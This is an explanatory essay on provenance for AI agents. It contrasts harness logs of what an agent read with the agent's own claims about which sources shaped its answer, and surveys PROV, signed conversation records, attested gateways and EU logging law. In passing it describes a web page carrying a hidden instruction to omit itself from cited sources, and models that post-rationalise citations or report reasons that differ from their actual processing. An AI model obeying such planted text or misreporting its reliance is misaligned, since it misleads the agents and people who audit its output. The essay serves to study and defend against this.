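# What an AI agent read and what shaped its answer: which record agent protocols should carry

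## What an agent's log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using ordinary software called a harness to search the web, read files, query databases or send messages. The model itself only takes in and writes text. When it writes a request to open a page, the harness fetches the page and adds the contents to the model's context. The context is all the text the model receives before it writes its next words: the operator's instructions, the user's question, the earlier steps and whatever the tools have returned so far. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

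Every request and result passes through the harness, so the harness can log them all. A retrieval record is a log entry, made outside the model, showing that the agent made a certain call or received a certain document. It is one form of provenance, a record of the people, things and processes involved in producing a piece of data. An agent's output often goes straight to another agent, tool or service that acts on it, called the next hop. The designers of agent protocols have to decide how much of the provenance to send with the output.

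*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) as the protocols that have gained the most ground among developers, judging by GitHub activity and reported adoption. MCP connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server offers functions to call, data to read and reusable prompt templates, and the agent's side sends structured requests and gets structured results back. The July 2026 revision replaced the older two-way sessions with a plain request-and-response design, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A server returns its result before the model has processed it, so the exchange can show what the agent received but not how the model used it.

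Agent2Agent (A2A) carries work from one agent to another. The Agentic AI Foundation describes it in terms of four objects: a card that advertises what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with an identifier and a state, a message, and an artifact, which is the task's output. The other agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan stay hidden by design. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents the protocol as a way for agents to work together even when they share no memory, tools or context. The receiver can therefore learn what the sender read only if the sender includes it in the message or the artifact.

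### Five pages and one date

Suppose someone asks an agent when a technical standard takes effect. The agent searches, opens five pages, A to E, and answers "1 March 2027", citing page A. Page A, from the standards body itself, and page B, a trade association's summary, both give that date. According to page C, which is from a site where anyone can post, there is no transition period, so the agent leaves out a caveat that products already on sale may have longer to comply. Pages D and E, about an older edition and a similarly numbered standard, don't affect the answer. A second agent then drafts a compliance plan from the answer.

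In this invented example, the effects of C, D and E are stipulated. Someone with only the harness's log would see five similar entries, each with a request, a returned page and a time. The example separates four things that are easy to confuse.

The material available to the agent includes everything its tools could have fetched. On the open web this is a vast amount, and no log lists it all. The log may include search results with the titles of pages the agent didn't open. If the standards body had posted a correction on a page the agent never opened, the correction was available but did not affect the run.

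The harness returned a far smaller set to the agent, pages A to E. The log is good evidence of what it returned, as long as one trusts whoever keeps the log. Signing the entries is one way to reduce the trust needed.

The agent writes that it used page A. This is a reliance claim, meaning a statement by the model about which inputs its output is based on. An ordinary citation is also a reliance claim. The harness can log the claim too, but the log entry proves only that the model wrote it.

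Suppose an agent reads pages A, B and C. Page C changes its answer, and A or B may have changed it too. A page influenced the answer if the answer would have been different without it. An ordinary log records only the run that took place, so to show that C had an influence, someone has to run the agent again without C or estimate the result of that run another way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. They call a link between two items in a run "instrumented" if the harness emitted it, "declared" if the agent reported it, and "inferred" if a person or a model worked it out afterwards. Use of a document is always instrumented, but dependence on it is always inferred, because establishing dependence takes a replay, the removal of an input, a deliberately injected fault or some way of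 tracking information through the run. Declared links are the weakest in their scheme, and they include links read off a model's written-out reasoning, because that reasoning is more text from the model and gives no direct view of the computation behind the answer. They note that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item that it never mentions. Page C is an unmentioned influence of this sort.

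| Source | Harness returned it | Agent cites it | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | Yes | Yes | Possibly supplied the date |
| Page B | Yes | No | Possibly supplied the date |
| Page C | Yes | No | Removed a caveat |
| Pages D and E | Yes | No | None |
| The model's training | No entry | No | Possibly supplied the date |

The last row is parametric memory, which is what a model learned in training as opposed to what it reads in its context. No retrieval log can show its influence. If the standards body announced the date before the model's training ended, the model may have been able to give "1 March 2027" before it opened any page. Recalling the date takes no tool call, so there is nothing to log. The harness can, however, log each access to notes an agent saved from earlier sessions, because it stores and retrieves them. Training also has less direct effects, on the search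 terms the model picks and the sites it treats as credible. The dropped caveat may well have come from training too, as general knowledge of how new standards are usually introduced.

This limits what one can infer from even a perfect log. The set of documents that the harness returned is an upper bound on those that shaped the answer, and it usually includes some that did not. Wang and colleagues restrict this bound to dependence on artefacts of the run, such as documents, tool outputs and messages. Parametric memory is not one of these artefacts, so the log sets no bound on how much the answer depended on it.

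### Use and derivation in PROV

The difficulty is older than language models. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general data model for provenance. *PROV-DM*, the final Recommendation (Moreau and Missier, 2013), describes entities, such as files, web pages or paintings, and activities, which use entities and produce new ones. Usage is the point at which an activity begins to use an entity, and generation is the point at which it finishes producing a new one. Derivation connects two entities when one is transformed into the other, updated to produce it, or used to construct it.

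Moreau and Missier write that a chain of usage and generation is "necessary" for derivation but "not sufficient", because some form of influence also has to occur during the activity. They give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the picture, yet people would not normally call the picture a derivation from that paint. PROV leaves open how to establish the influence, so whoever records a derivation has determined it by "unspecified means".

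In PROV's notation, slightly abbreviated, the log of the example comes to this:

```
used(answering, A)
used(answering, B)
used(answering, C)
used(answering, D)
used(answering, E)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, answering)
```

The log has no line of the form `wasDerivedFrom(answer, A)`, and nobody can compute one from the lines it does have. The paint passage is in an explanatory part of the Recommendation that does not bind implementers, but the more formal documents are consistent with it. Under the inference rules that the W3C issued alongside the model, a derivation that names its activity, usage and generation implies that the usage and generation took place, but no rule infers a derivation from a usage and a generation. The rule for communication between activities does work in both directions, so if one activity generated something and another used it, the second was informed by the first.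 A reader of the log can therefore infer that the agent drafting the compliance plan was informed by the run that produced the date, but not that the date came from page A.

Cheney (2013), in *Semantics of the PROV Data Model*, puts the point in terms of logic. He attaches to each derivation a path that alternates between entities and activities, here

answer · generation · answering · usage · page

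and he notes that a record will in general contain many paths of this shape that belong to no derivation. To infer a derivation from a path alone is therefore unsound. All five pages in the example have such a path. If each of the five possible derivations can hold or fail separately, the log is compatible with 2⁵ = 32 different accounts of which pages the answer came from, and one of the 32 is that it came from none of them.

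If the harness logged the run in finer steps, recording each call to the model as a separate activity, the same 32 accounts would remain, because the call that produces the answer normally has all five pages in its context. A log can still rule out some pages. Cheney's axioms require the usage in a derivation to come no later than the generation, so if the agent opened page E only after it had finished the answer, E is ruled out and 16 accounts remain. A page that the harness never returned is also ruled out, except for any influence it had through the model's training.

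PROV's use of the word "influence" can mislead here. Under the W3C rules, an entity influences any activity that uses it, so a search of the record for everything that influenced the answering run would return D and E simply because the run took them in. To show that a page influenced the answer, rather than just the process, the log would need a derivation, which it lacks.

The second agent's plan derives from the answer, and the answer derives from page C, but it is unclear whether the plan therefore derives from C. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) reports that the PROV working group could not reach a consensus on this question. The standard does not treat derivation as transitive, though an application may do so for its own purposes. The doubt is reasonable, because C can change the answer, and the answer can shape the plan, without C having any effect on the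 plan. This would happen if the company had nothing on sale yet, since its plan would be the same with or without the caveat about existing products. If the company has a warehouse full of stock, C does affect the plan, which may have the company withdraw products it could have gone on selling.

### Supported and faithful citations

Whether page A backs the date it is cited for is a separate question from whether the agent gave that date because of A, though the two are easy to confuse. A citation is supported if its source backs the claim, whether or not the model used that source. Much of the literature calls such a citation "correct". A citation is faithful if its source both backs the claim and causally influenced it. The corresponding terms for attribution are "corroborative", for pointing to sources that back a statement, and "contributive", for pointing to sources that helped produce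 it, so a faithful citation is both.

The agent drafting the plan can check whether page A supports the claim by reading the page, without access to the first agent's run. According to Wang and colleagues, support is decided by comparing the contents of the claim and the source, regardless of which agent was involved or how it worked. Influence is a fact about the run, so reading page A can't establish it.

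An agent could produce the same sentence with the same citation in several ways. The model may have read the date on page A and repeated it, in which case the citation is faithful. It may have taken the date from page B but cited A because a standards body looks more authoritative. Or it may have known the date from training and then attached a page that happened to agree, which is known as post-rationalisation. In the last two cases, if A had no influence on the claim, the citation is supported but unfaithful. Such a citation still serves a reader who only wants the right date, but it misleads one who is trying to find out which page influenced the agent.

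A tool's output can also influence a decision without justifying it, according to Wang and colleagues, and page C did so here. An agent might also misread page D and cite it for a date that the page does not contain. Page D would then have contributed to the claim without corroborating it, so the citation would be unsupported and, by the definition above, unfaithful.

A faithful citation can also leave out something important. If the date did come from page A, an agent that follows up the citation will find the date confirmed, but no sign of page C or of the missing caveat. The citation doesn't rule out that another page shaped the rest of the answer, and a citation attached to a sentence has no obvious place to record that a page caused the model to leave something out.

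### What could travel with the answer

When the first agent passes "1 March 2027" to the second, the protocol could carry only verifiable records of what the first agent read. The message would then contain the harness's entries for pages A to E, but nothing from the model about which pages influenced its answer. The second agent would see that one of the five pages came from an open posting site and would have to decide whether that made the date less reliable.

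Alternatively, the first agent could send its own account of what mattered, which at a minimum is its citation of page A. In a fuller format, the model could list every source it relied on for each claim and mention any that led it to leave something out. The second agent would get a shorter list, which could omit D and E, but it would have to rely on the model's own report that the list was accurate.

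The remaining option is to send both and distinguish them with trust labels, which are fields that record who vouches for each piece of provenance and how they established it. The entries for A to E would be labeled as records made by the harness, and the citation of A as a statement by the model. If anyone had measured a page's influence, that estimate could have its own label.

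## The case for sending only verifiable records of what was read

On the strictest view, the second agent should receive the entries for pages A to E and nothing about which of them mattered, because a stranger can use provenance only if someone other than the model is accountable for it. If a harness operator signs a false entry for page C, others may be able to disprove it, since the site that served the page may have its own log and a second recorder may have seen the same call. But no one can use a log to disprove the model's claim that it relied on page A, so a sender who wants the date to look official can name page A in a reliance field with little risk.

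An honest sender's account can also be wrong, because the model writes it after reading all five pages, and any of them may contain text aimed at the model. If page C contained a hidden instruction to leave it out of any list of sources, a model that obeyed would name only page A. The harness would still log page C, because it copies the text without acting on it.

The receiver is often a program whose developer decided in advance what to do with each field. A field that arrives over an authenticated connection, under a name from a published specification, looks established. In *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, Bondar (2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for this error in data that agents get from tools, where weakly supported data gains standing just by crossing a trusted interface. An agent's claim about what it relied on could gain standing the same way if it were sent in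 a protocol field. Bondar also argues that adding a component to judge the content doesn't solve the problem, because receivers will overtrust its "certified" label. The proposal therefore certifies who supplied the data, not whether the data is true. People who want protocols to carry only records would similarly include what the agent read and leave out claims about what influenced its answer.

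### From a tool call to a checkable record

The first step is capture. The harness, or a proxy between the harness and the tools, writes down each call and each result. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format for this in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols. Their format has five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Slightly simplified, the two entries for page A might look like this:

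```
{ "type": "tool-call", "name": "fetch",
  "input": "address of page A", "call-id": "c1" }
{ "type": "tool-result", "call-id": "c1",
  "output": "text of page A", "status": "success" }
```

The shared identifier links the result to the call. Another field can name the software that made the record, as distinct from the agent that did the work. But timestamps and the identifiers that link calls to results are optional. Even a record with an empty list of entries conforms to the format, so a receiver has to set its own minimum requirements.

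A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces any amount of data to a short digest. Any change to the data changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different page with the same digest. If the harness records the digest of page A, the second agent can fetch the page, compute its digest and compare the two. A match shows that both agents received the same bytes, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because the page may have changed between the two fetches.

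From an address alone, the receiver may not be able to tell which version of a document the agent read. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that approves a vendor under a risk threshold the company had replaced about a year earlier, because the old and new policies are in the same search index. Six months later, no record shows which version the agent read. The paper's system gives every document a hashed version history and logs the version at each access.

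They also tested whether repeating a search would return the same documents. With 50 queries over 1,060 synthetic documents, a vector search with realistic production settings returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries. The mean overlap between sets was 0.611, where 1 means identical. The lead author works for a vendor in this market, but the result supports the modest point that a receiver can't count on reconstructing the list later by rerunning the search. Sulpovar and colleagues go further when they write that such traces let an organisation work out which versions "informed an agent output", but the traces show only which versions the agent consumed.

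The recorder then signs the whole record, which Birkholz and colleagues put in an envelope called COSE_Sign1, from an existing standard for signing compact binary data. The envelope contains a protected header, an unprotected header, the record and a signature that covers the protected header and the record. The unprotected header holds the session identifier, the agent's vendor, the start and end times and, optionally, a digest of the record, so that a receiver can read these without unpacking everything.

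Anyone who handles the message in transit can alter the unprotected header without breaking the signature. The digest still helps detect accidental damage or match a record stored elsewhere. A receiver that checks only the digest has no protection against an attacker, who can replace the record and the digest together.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key produced the record and that nobody has changed it since. Birkholz and colleagues state that the signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are truthful, that nobody can detect a change made before signing, and that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Slides introducing their draft at an IETF meeting contained a less careful claim, "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

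The limits matter most for reasoning entries, which hold whatever written-out reasoning the model exposes. Signing one proves at most that the model wrote the text, not that the text describes how the model reached its answer. Birkholz and colleagues themselves list a divergence between visible and actual reasoning among the problems that records should help to detect. Some providers also encrypt the reasoning, so the entry may have no readable content. Anyone who applies the strict view consistently has to leave these entries out of the records that are sent, or they will readmit the model's own account under someone else's signature.

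A log that grows over time needs something more, because its keeper could quietly drop an entry between signatures. Bondar's design chains the entries. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If the operator deletes the entry for page C, the third of five, every later hash changes, but the operator can recompute them. Others can detect the deletion only if someone outside already holds one of the old values, so Bondar recommends regularly lodging the latest hash with an external log. Cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain with no visible fault, so detecting that also requires an outside copy. Birkholz and colleagues use one signature over the record instead of chaining entries. The recorder signs at the end of the conversation or at defined checkpoints, so an agent that hands over an answer in the middle of a long run needs a checkpoint there.

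Who holds the signing key also matters. Hood (2026) proposes that the platform operating the log should sign it, so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. Bondar has the source itself sign a hash of the query, the response, the time, the agent's identity and a random number that prevents reuse. Even the harness could not then alter the text of page A unnoticed. But every source has to take part, and the institution behind it has to be audited first. Under the stricter levels of Bondar's scheme, the software rejects responses from unregistered sources, so the agent in the example would probably never have seen page C. That would have kept the caveat in the answer, but the same rule would also shut out most of the open web.

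A transparency log is an optional last layer. It is a public or shared list that its operator can add to but not remove from, and it returns a receipt for each statement registered. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) distinguish the log's role from that of attestation, which is a signed statement, often rooted in hardware, about the software that made a record. Attestation is evidence of whether the record is authentic, while a receipt is evidence of whether it existed in this form when the recorder registered it. A receipt doesn't show that a record is true, but once the record is registered, its author can no longer replace it.

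The second agent then has several checks to make before it uses the list:

1. It confirms that the signing key belongs to a recorder it has reason to trust and that nobody has revoked the key.
2. It verifies the signature over the record, and takes the session details from inside the record instead of from the unprotected header.
3. It recomputes any digests and follows the chain, if there is one.
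4. It compares the attested software with the version it expects and checks the log's receipt, if the sender supplied them.
5. It confirms that the answer it received is the answer in the record.

The last check is easy to forget, but without it a sender could attach the genuine record of a careful run to an answer that came from somewhere else.

### An attested gateway for tool calls

With most of these steps, the receiver must still trust whoever runs the recorder. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, describes a way to reduce the need for that trust under the Model Context Protocol. The article, published on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, promotes an open-source project called cMCP, so its account of the benefits comes from an advocate, though Siddique is fairly open about the gaps.

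The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway instead of directly to the tools. The gateway runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that keeps code and data encrypted and shields them from the machine's own operator. It checks each call against a written policy and allows it, blocks it or redacts part of it. The hardware attestation records a fingerprint of the policy before the gateway handles any calls, so an outsider can confirm that the approved rules were the ones that ran. The gateway adds each call to a sealed chain and issues a signed claim that anyone can check offline against the chip maker's published keys. By default it issues one claim per session, but an operator can configure it to issue one per call.

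The claim covers which tools the agent called, what the policy decided about each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. It does not yet cover the tool server, the software that fetches the page. If that server returned a doctored copy of page A, the gateway's evidence would still verify. Siddique leaves attesting the server to later work and says the connection to a transparency log is in progress.

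The hardware guarantee depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and it assumes that the attacker has no physical access. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing under $1,000. The project also runs in a software mode without special hardware, so a receiver has to check which mode produced a claim. An attested policy may also be a bad one. Siddique's own assessment is that the design leaves fewer parties to trust.

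### Where the proposals stand

None of the agent-specific formats above is an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after six months unless a new one replaces it. A draft adopted by a working group normally has "ietf" near the start of its file name, but the drafts above have an author's surname there.

| Proposal | From | Latest known version | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
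| Agent conversation records | Birkholz and colleagues | 31 August 2026 | Individual draft |
| Auditing architecture | Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026 | Individual draft, expires 11 March 2027 |
| Source-signed tool responses | Bondar | March 2026 | Individual draft, expiry date 2 September 2026 |
| Operator-signed agent log | Hood | May 2026 | Individual draft, expiry date 27 November 2026 |

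Several of these drafts build on a general design for transparency logs that is further along in standardization than they are. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which describes the design, became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. The design covers signed statements of any kind and has no special fields for agents.

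In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session at an IETF meeting to form a working group on auditing agents. The request was declined on 6 July, according to its IETF history. Work on the architecture continued, as the September version shows, but a developer who builds on any of these formats today should expect the fields to change.

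### What record-keeping law asks for

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. For certain biometric identification systems, they must at least record the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. That input data is the closest Article 12 comes to requiring a record of what shaped the output, and ordinary software can log it because the match comes from a database comparison. The article does not require the system's own account of which inputs it relied on.

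Birkholz and colleagues compared the Act with ten other laws, standards and guidance documents and sorted their demands into eleven categories, including timestamps, the identity of the actor, inputs and outputs, retention and protection against tampering. None of the eleven is a statement of reliance. Their table pairs reasoning entries with Article 12, which is a generous reading of a duty to log events. The strongest support for going further comes from the payment card industry's guidance on AI, under which logs should, where possible, be enough to audit the "reasoning process" behind an output. A model's written reasoning may satisfy an auditor there, but it would still be the model's own account of how it reached the output.

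The Act entered into force in August 2024, but as adopted, its logging duty applies to most high-risk systems only from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III. Whether the duty already binds a given system depends on any amendments made since. Once it applies, providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Other regimes set longer periods, and Birkholz and colleagues recommend twelve months as a common minimum.

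The law gives the strict view only limited support. An agent that looks up the date of a technical standard may well fall outside the high-risk category. Article 12 also concerns what a system can record, and does not require anyone to pass the log to the next agent. It shows that legislators considered event logs worth having, but leaves protocol designers to decide what agents should pass on.

### Privacy, memory and exposure without use

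A full record can expose confidential information. The search terms alone might reveal to a competitor which product a company is about to launch. Birkholz and colleagues warn that tool inputs may contain passwords and access keys, and that results may contain personal data. They also warn that a malicious instruction preserved in the record may take effect when another AI system reads it. If page C contained such an instruction, forwarding the complete text would expose the second agent to the attack.

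Sending digests instead of contents deals with much of this. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that records refer to tool outputs by hash, with the contents held elsewhere under access controls or encrypted for a particular auditor. But the second agent learns almost nothing from a digest of a private document unless it can also obtain the document. If the contents are short or predictable, anyone with the digest can guess them by hashing likely candidates and comparing. Registering even a bare digest in a public log reveals that an interaction took place, and when.

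The other remedy is redaction. IETF slides about carrying these records in an existing conversation format describe removing a single entry that contains personal data and keeping the rest. Removing anything after signing breaks the signature, so the recorder has to redact before signing or sign the redacted version. A redacted record should also show that something is missing. If the entry for page C were removed without a marker, the second agent would count four pages and have no reason to ask about a fifth.

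The objection that the log doesn't show what a model remembers from training is harder to answer. Supporters of the strict view can fairly reply that a receiver couldn't check a model's statement that it "knew this already". The record can at least identify the model. Birkholz and colleagues require the model's name and provider, from which a receiver can often find out roughly when the training data ended. A model whose data ended before the standards body announced the date is unlikely to have remembered it, but a later model might have.

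The most common complaint is that a record of what an agent read doesn't show what it used. Pages D and E are on the list but did not affect the answer. Supporters of the strict view concede this, but they must also concede that a signed list can mislead in the same way as a reliance claim. A hurried developer may see five pages under a valid signature and store them as "sources of the answer". Bondar's worry about trusted interfaces applies here too, and cryptography makes the interface look more trustworthy. Naming the field "returned to agent" rather than "sources" would help prevent this mistake.

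### The record as an outer bound

A list of what an agent read is still useful for ruling things out. If the record is complete, it includes every retrieved item whose contents influenced the answer, although it doesn't show which items those were. Suppose a company has complete records for 1,000 of its agents' answers and learns that page C is wrong. If page C appears in 40 of the records, the company can rule out direct retrieval of page C as a source of error in the other 960 answers without querying a model. It still doesn't know which of the 40 went wrong. The benefit is smaller for a long run, because a list of 300 pages rules out very little within that run.

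The bound holds only if all outside material that can reach the model passes through the recorder, and the recorder logs all of it. Bondar calls the first condition complete mediation, which means that the agent has no direct network access and, ideally, that the network itself enforces this. A signature can't establish complete mediation, and neither can an attested gateway, because its attestation covers only the calls that went through it and not a second connection that bypasses it. The receiver therefore needs evidence about how the operator set up the agent's environment as well as about the log.

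The recorder must also log everything the model received. If the harness shortens page B before passing it on, the record lists more than the model saw, so the bound is loose but still valid. If the harness adds a note of its own after the logging point, the bound fails because the record omits something the model saw. The operator's instructions and the user's attached files belong in the record for the same reason, even though no tool call fetched them.

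Some unlogged channels are easy to miss. An agent with access to a command line might run a script that downloads a page and prints a two-line summary. The harness logs the command and the summary, which is the agent's immediate input, but not the page. A search tool that consults another model before replying leaves a similar gap. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to produce their own records, which could fill the gap, but they acknowledge that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record, or operators who collude across all the roles.

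A page can also affect the answer without reaching the model, and the bound does not cover such pages. If a search engine had ranked page C first and pushed the standards body's correction to the second page of results, the correction's absence would have shaped the answer.

Inherited content causes a different failure. An agent may save its conclusion to a company database and read it back a week later as if it were an independent source. In Bondar's scheme, the database would return it with a valid signature. In Bondar's formal model of this case, a search of 286 states found no way for an agent to certify its own text if agents could not influence what registered sources hold. Without that restriction, an agent could do so in three steps. Bondar suggests read-only access, giving no weight to data that the same agent wrote, and having the institution review new material before anyone can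 query it.

The same thing happens between agents. The second agent's log contains the answer "1 March 2027" and the first agent's message. It does not contain page C, although page C is the reason the compliance plan has no transition period. The log correctly bounds what the second agent received directly, but it is misleading about where the plan's contents came from. To restore the bound, someone has to combine the second agent's record with those of every earlier agent, and each record has to be complete. If even one agent kept no record, any page could have influenced the plan through that agent.

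Combining the agents' records requires a shared identifier. A finalised Model Context Protocol proposal describes how requests can carry trace identifiers that link logs across systems, but it doesn't add a signature to them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each agent pass on such identifiers, and they also describe agents sending their records to the next agent's store over the connection they already share. They note that the identifiers reveal the rough size of a workflow and who took part in it, and suggest that an organisation could replace the chain of participants with an opaque reference at its boundary. The second agent would then know that earlier records exist, but to find page C it would have to ask someone who can resolve the reference.

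## The case for sending the agent's own account of what mattered

Even if the second agent obtains every earlier agent's complete records, it still has to find the entries that matter. The run about the technical standard has only five entries, but an agent that researches a market or debugs a system may leave hundreds, in chronological order. Nothing in such a log marks the entries a conclusion depends on. People who want agents to send their own account of what mattered start from this problem.

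At its simplest, the account names a source for each claim, and ideally the passage too:

```
claim:   the standard takes effect on 1 March 2027
source:  page A, section on dates
claim:   products already on sale get no transition period
source:  page C, second paragraph
```

The second claim would help the agent drafting the compliance plan more than the whole log would. It shows that the only basis for leaving out the transition period is one page from a site where anyone can post, and the agent or its developer can open that page and overrule it. A format in which the agent states its assumptions as claims can record this kind of omission, which an ordinary citation can't.

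Naming a source for each claim saves the receiver more work as the run gets longer. If an answer makes 20 claims and the log contains 40 pages, a receiver with only the log may have to compare every claim with every page, which is 800 comparisons. With the agent's account, it starts with 20 and checks other pages only when the named source doesn't support the claim. The account also lets people correct the agent's reading of a source. The standards body can dispute the agent's claim that page C establishes there is no transition period, whereas a log would correctly show only that the agent opened the page.

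### Whether reasons can be recovered from a log

Vispute and Kadam of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure argue in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) that nobody can in general recover an agent's reasons from the log in a usable form unless the agent writes them down at the time. Their proposed format, the Agent Execution Record, has fields at each step for why the agent chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that conclusion changed its strategy. The record also holds each version of the agent's plan and a final verdict that lists the steps supporting it.

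In their example, an agent investigates failed connections to a database. It checks that the database's name resolves to network addresses, then checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections on each machine. The listener on the third machine is down, so the agent revises its plan, looks into that machine and concludes that the machine ran out of memory.

The saved state after step k is Sₖ = (Mₖ, Cₖ, Tₖ), for the message history, the framework's own variables and the tool calls. The reasons are Rₖ = (Iₖ, Oₖ, Nₖ, Pₖ), for intent, observation, inference and plan version. Vispute and Kadam propose that Sₖ is not in general enough to reconstruct Rₖ faithfully in a fixed format that allows comparison between runs. They give three sources of ambiguity, but don't say that extracting reasons is logically impossible.

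An agent can take the same action for different reasons. In one run, the agent checks the listeners because it plans to go through every layer of the system from the top down. In another, it makes identical tool calls because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message.

The same result can also support different observations. The log records that the tool returned "Node3: TNS-12541 no listener", but the agent has to infer that this explains the failures users reported. Anyone looking for that inference would have to pick it out of text that also contains planning and hedging, and would sometimes get it wrong.

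Inferences about what to do next are the least stable. The agent might write that it has found the immediate cause and will now investigate the third machine. Whether it writes this, and in what words, depends on the model, the prompt and the randomness of sampling, so inferences extracted from 1,000 investigations would be hard to compare.

The example of the two runs is a good argument against a record that contains only calls and results, which is what the strict view would send, but a weaker one against a full log. Vispute and Kadam stipulate that the log includes the full text of every model response and that nothing is hidden. If the agent in the first run had written down its top-down plan, the two texts would differ and a reader could tell the runs apart. If the texts were identical, the same model had the same input both times and would have computed the same probabilities for its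 next words, apart from small numerical differences. Any difference in intent would then have to lie outside the log, for instance in reasoning that the provider encrypts, or arise only when the model wrote its explanation.

The remaining point is a practical one about format. It matters to a team that runs hundreds of investigations a day and wants to know how often its agent changes plan after the first step, which is the use Vispute and Kadam have in mind, but less to the next recipient in a chain, which has only one answer to assess.

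A bigger gap in the argument is that the model's statement may not give the true reason when the log leaves it open. The agent that reacted to "TNS" might report a systematic plan because that sounds more professional. Vispute and Kadam object to extracting reasons from a log partly because a stated intent may be a rationalisation, and they acknowledge that the same objection applies to an intent field that the model fills in. They add that agents may fill the fields with plausible but empty text, that model families explain themselves in different styles, and that asking for reasons may produce more words without more insight.

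Vispute and Kadam reply that self-reported reasons are far more useful than none, and that people can test them once they exist. A team could compare the agent's stated confidence with experts' verdicts, or see whether an agent that reports ruling out a cause ran the relevant check. They also describe comparing the self-reports with independently intercepted tool calls. They have planned their evaluation but not run it, so they have no figures yet for how accurate the fields are.

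They also point out that medicine and law rely on self-reports. Doctors write their own case notes and judges write their own opinions, and audits depend on both. But others can question a doctor about her notes, and she can lose her licence for falsifying them, while any penalty for a model's false account would have to fall on its operator.

But the comparison does show why such documents are useful even if they misdescribe the author's thinking. The next doctor wants the findings and a list of what the first doctor ruled out, and can repeat a test that looks doubtful. An appeal court can examine whether the reasons in an opinion support the ruling without establishing what actually led the judge to it.

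### Two readings of a reliance claim

When an agent writes that its answer is "based on page A", it could mean that page A supports the answer, or that page A is why the agent gave it. Reading the page lets a receiver check whether it supports the answer, as with an ordinary citation, but not whether it is why the agent gave that answer.

Wang and colleagues formalize the separation by treating the record of which evidence supports which claim as a projection of the full graph of a run. The projection drops the links that describe cause and procedure. Different runs can have the same projection, so the record of support for an answer isn't enough to work out how the agent reached it.

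In Vispute and Kadam's example, the verdict lists steps 2, 3 and 4 as evidence that the machine ran out of memory. The list is reasonable as evidence for a memory failure but doubtful as an account of what shaped the conclusion. It omits step 1, the name lookup, which Vispute and Kadam describe as exploratory and not contributing to the verdict. Yet the verdict cites step 1 as the reason for rejecting two other explanations, and if the lookup had failed, the agent might well have investigated something else.

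A reader can also dispute one of the claims in the example. The verdict rules out a network fault on the grounds that step 1 found all the machines reachable. But the entry for step 1 shows only that the tool looked up a name and got three addresses, which doesn't test whether any machine responds. An engineer who follows the pointer can spot the gap in a minute, without any theory of what the model was doing. Without the pointer, she would first have to guess which step the agent thought ruled out a network fault.

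Most of the case for sending claims needs only this first reading. The second agent has to check whether the date is right and find the page that confirms it. Its developer wants to find the claim with the weakest backing, and the standards body wants to correct a misreading. None of these tasks requires knowing whether page A caused the sentence. The second reading matters to someone investigating how a bad page affected an answer, or whether the agent followed an instruction hidden in one.

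The first reading also has a weakness in that an agent can support every claim it makes and still leave out the evidence against them. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) argues that a research agent's report can mislead even when all its citations check out, if the search did not surface a representative selection of the available documents. The paper's proposed correction uses logged probabilities that the agent would select each document, which a list of citations does not contain. In the running example, correct citations for the date would not show that the caveat is missing.

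### Pages consulted and pages cited

The agent's list is usually much shorter than the log, but the gap varies by product. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two lists for 13,929 answers from 11 search models in March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a site where users put the same question to two models. Perplexity's Sonar models had a median of 10 pages in the search log and 5 in the citations. Google's Gemini models had medians of 4 and 0, and gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models, both medians were 2.

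Strauss and colleagues think the GPT-4o result looks like perfect disclosure because OpenAI had trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages. In support, they found that 7% of the pages those models cited were missing from the logs. A small gap between the lists can therefore mean either that the agent credited everything it read or that the log is incomplete.

All of these models are now old. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) give newer and larger counts from 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. They also sent 1,000 prompts to recent models from the same companies through their APIs.

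| Assistant | Search results per prompt (mean) | Pages cited per answer (mean) | Share of results cited | Share cited in the API test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
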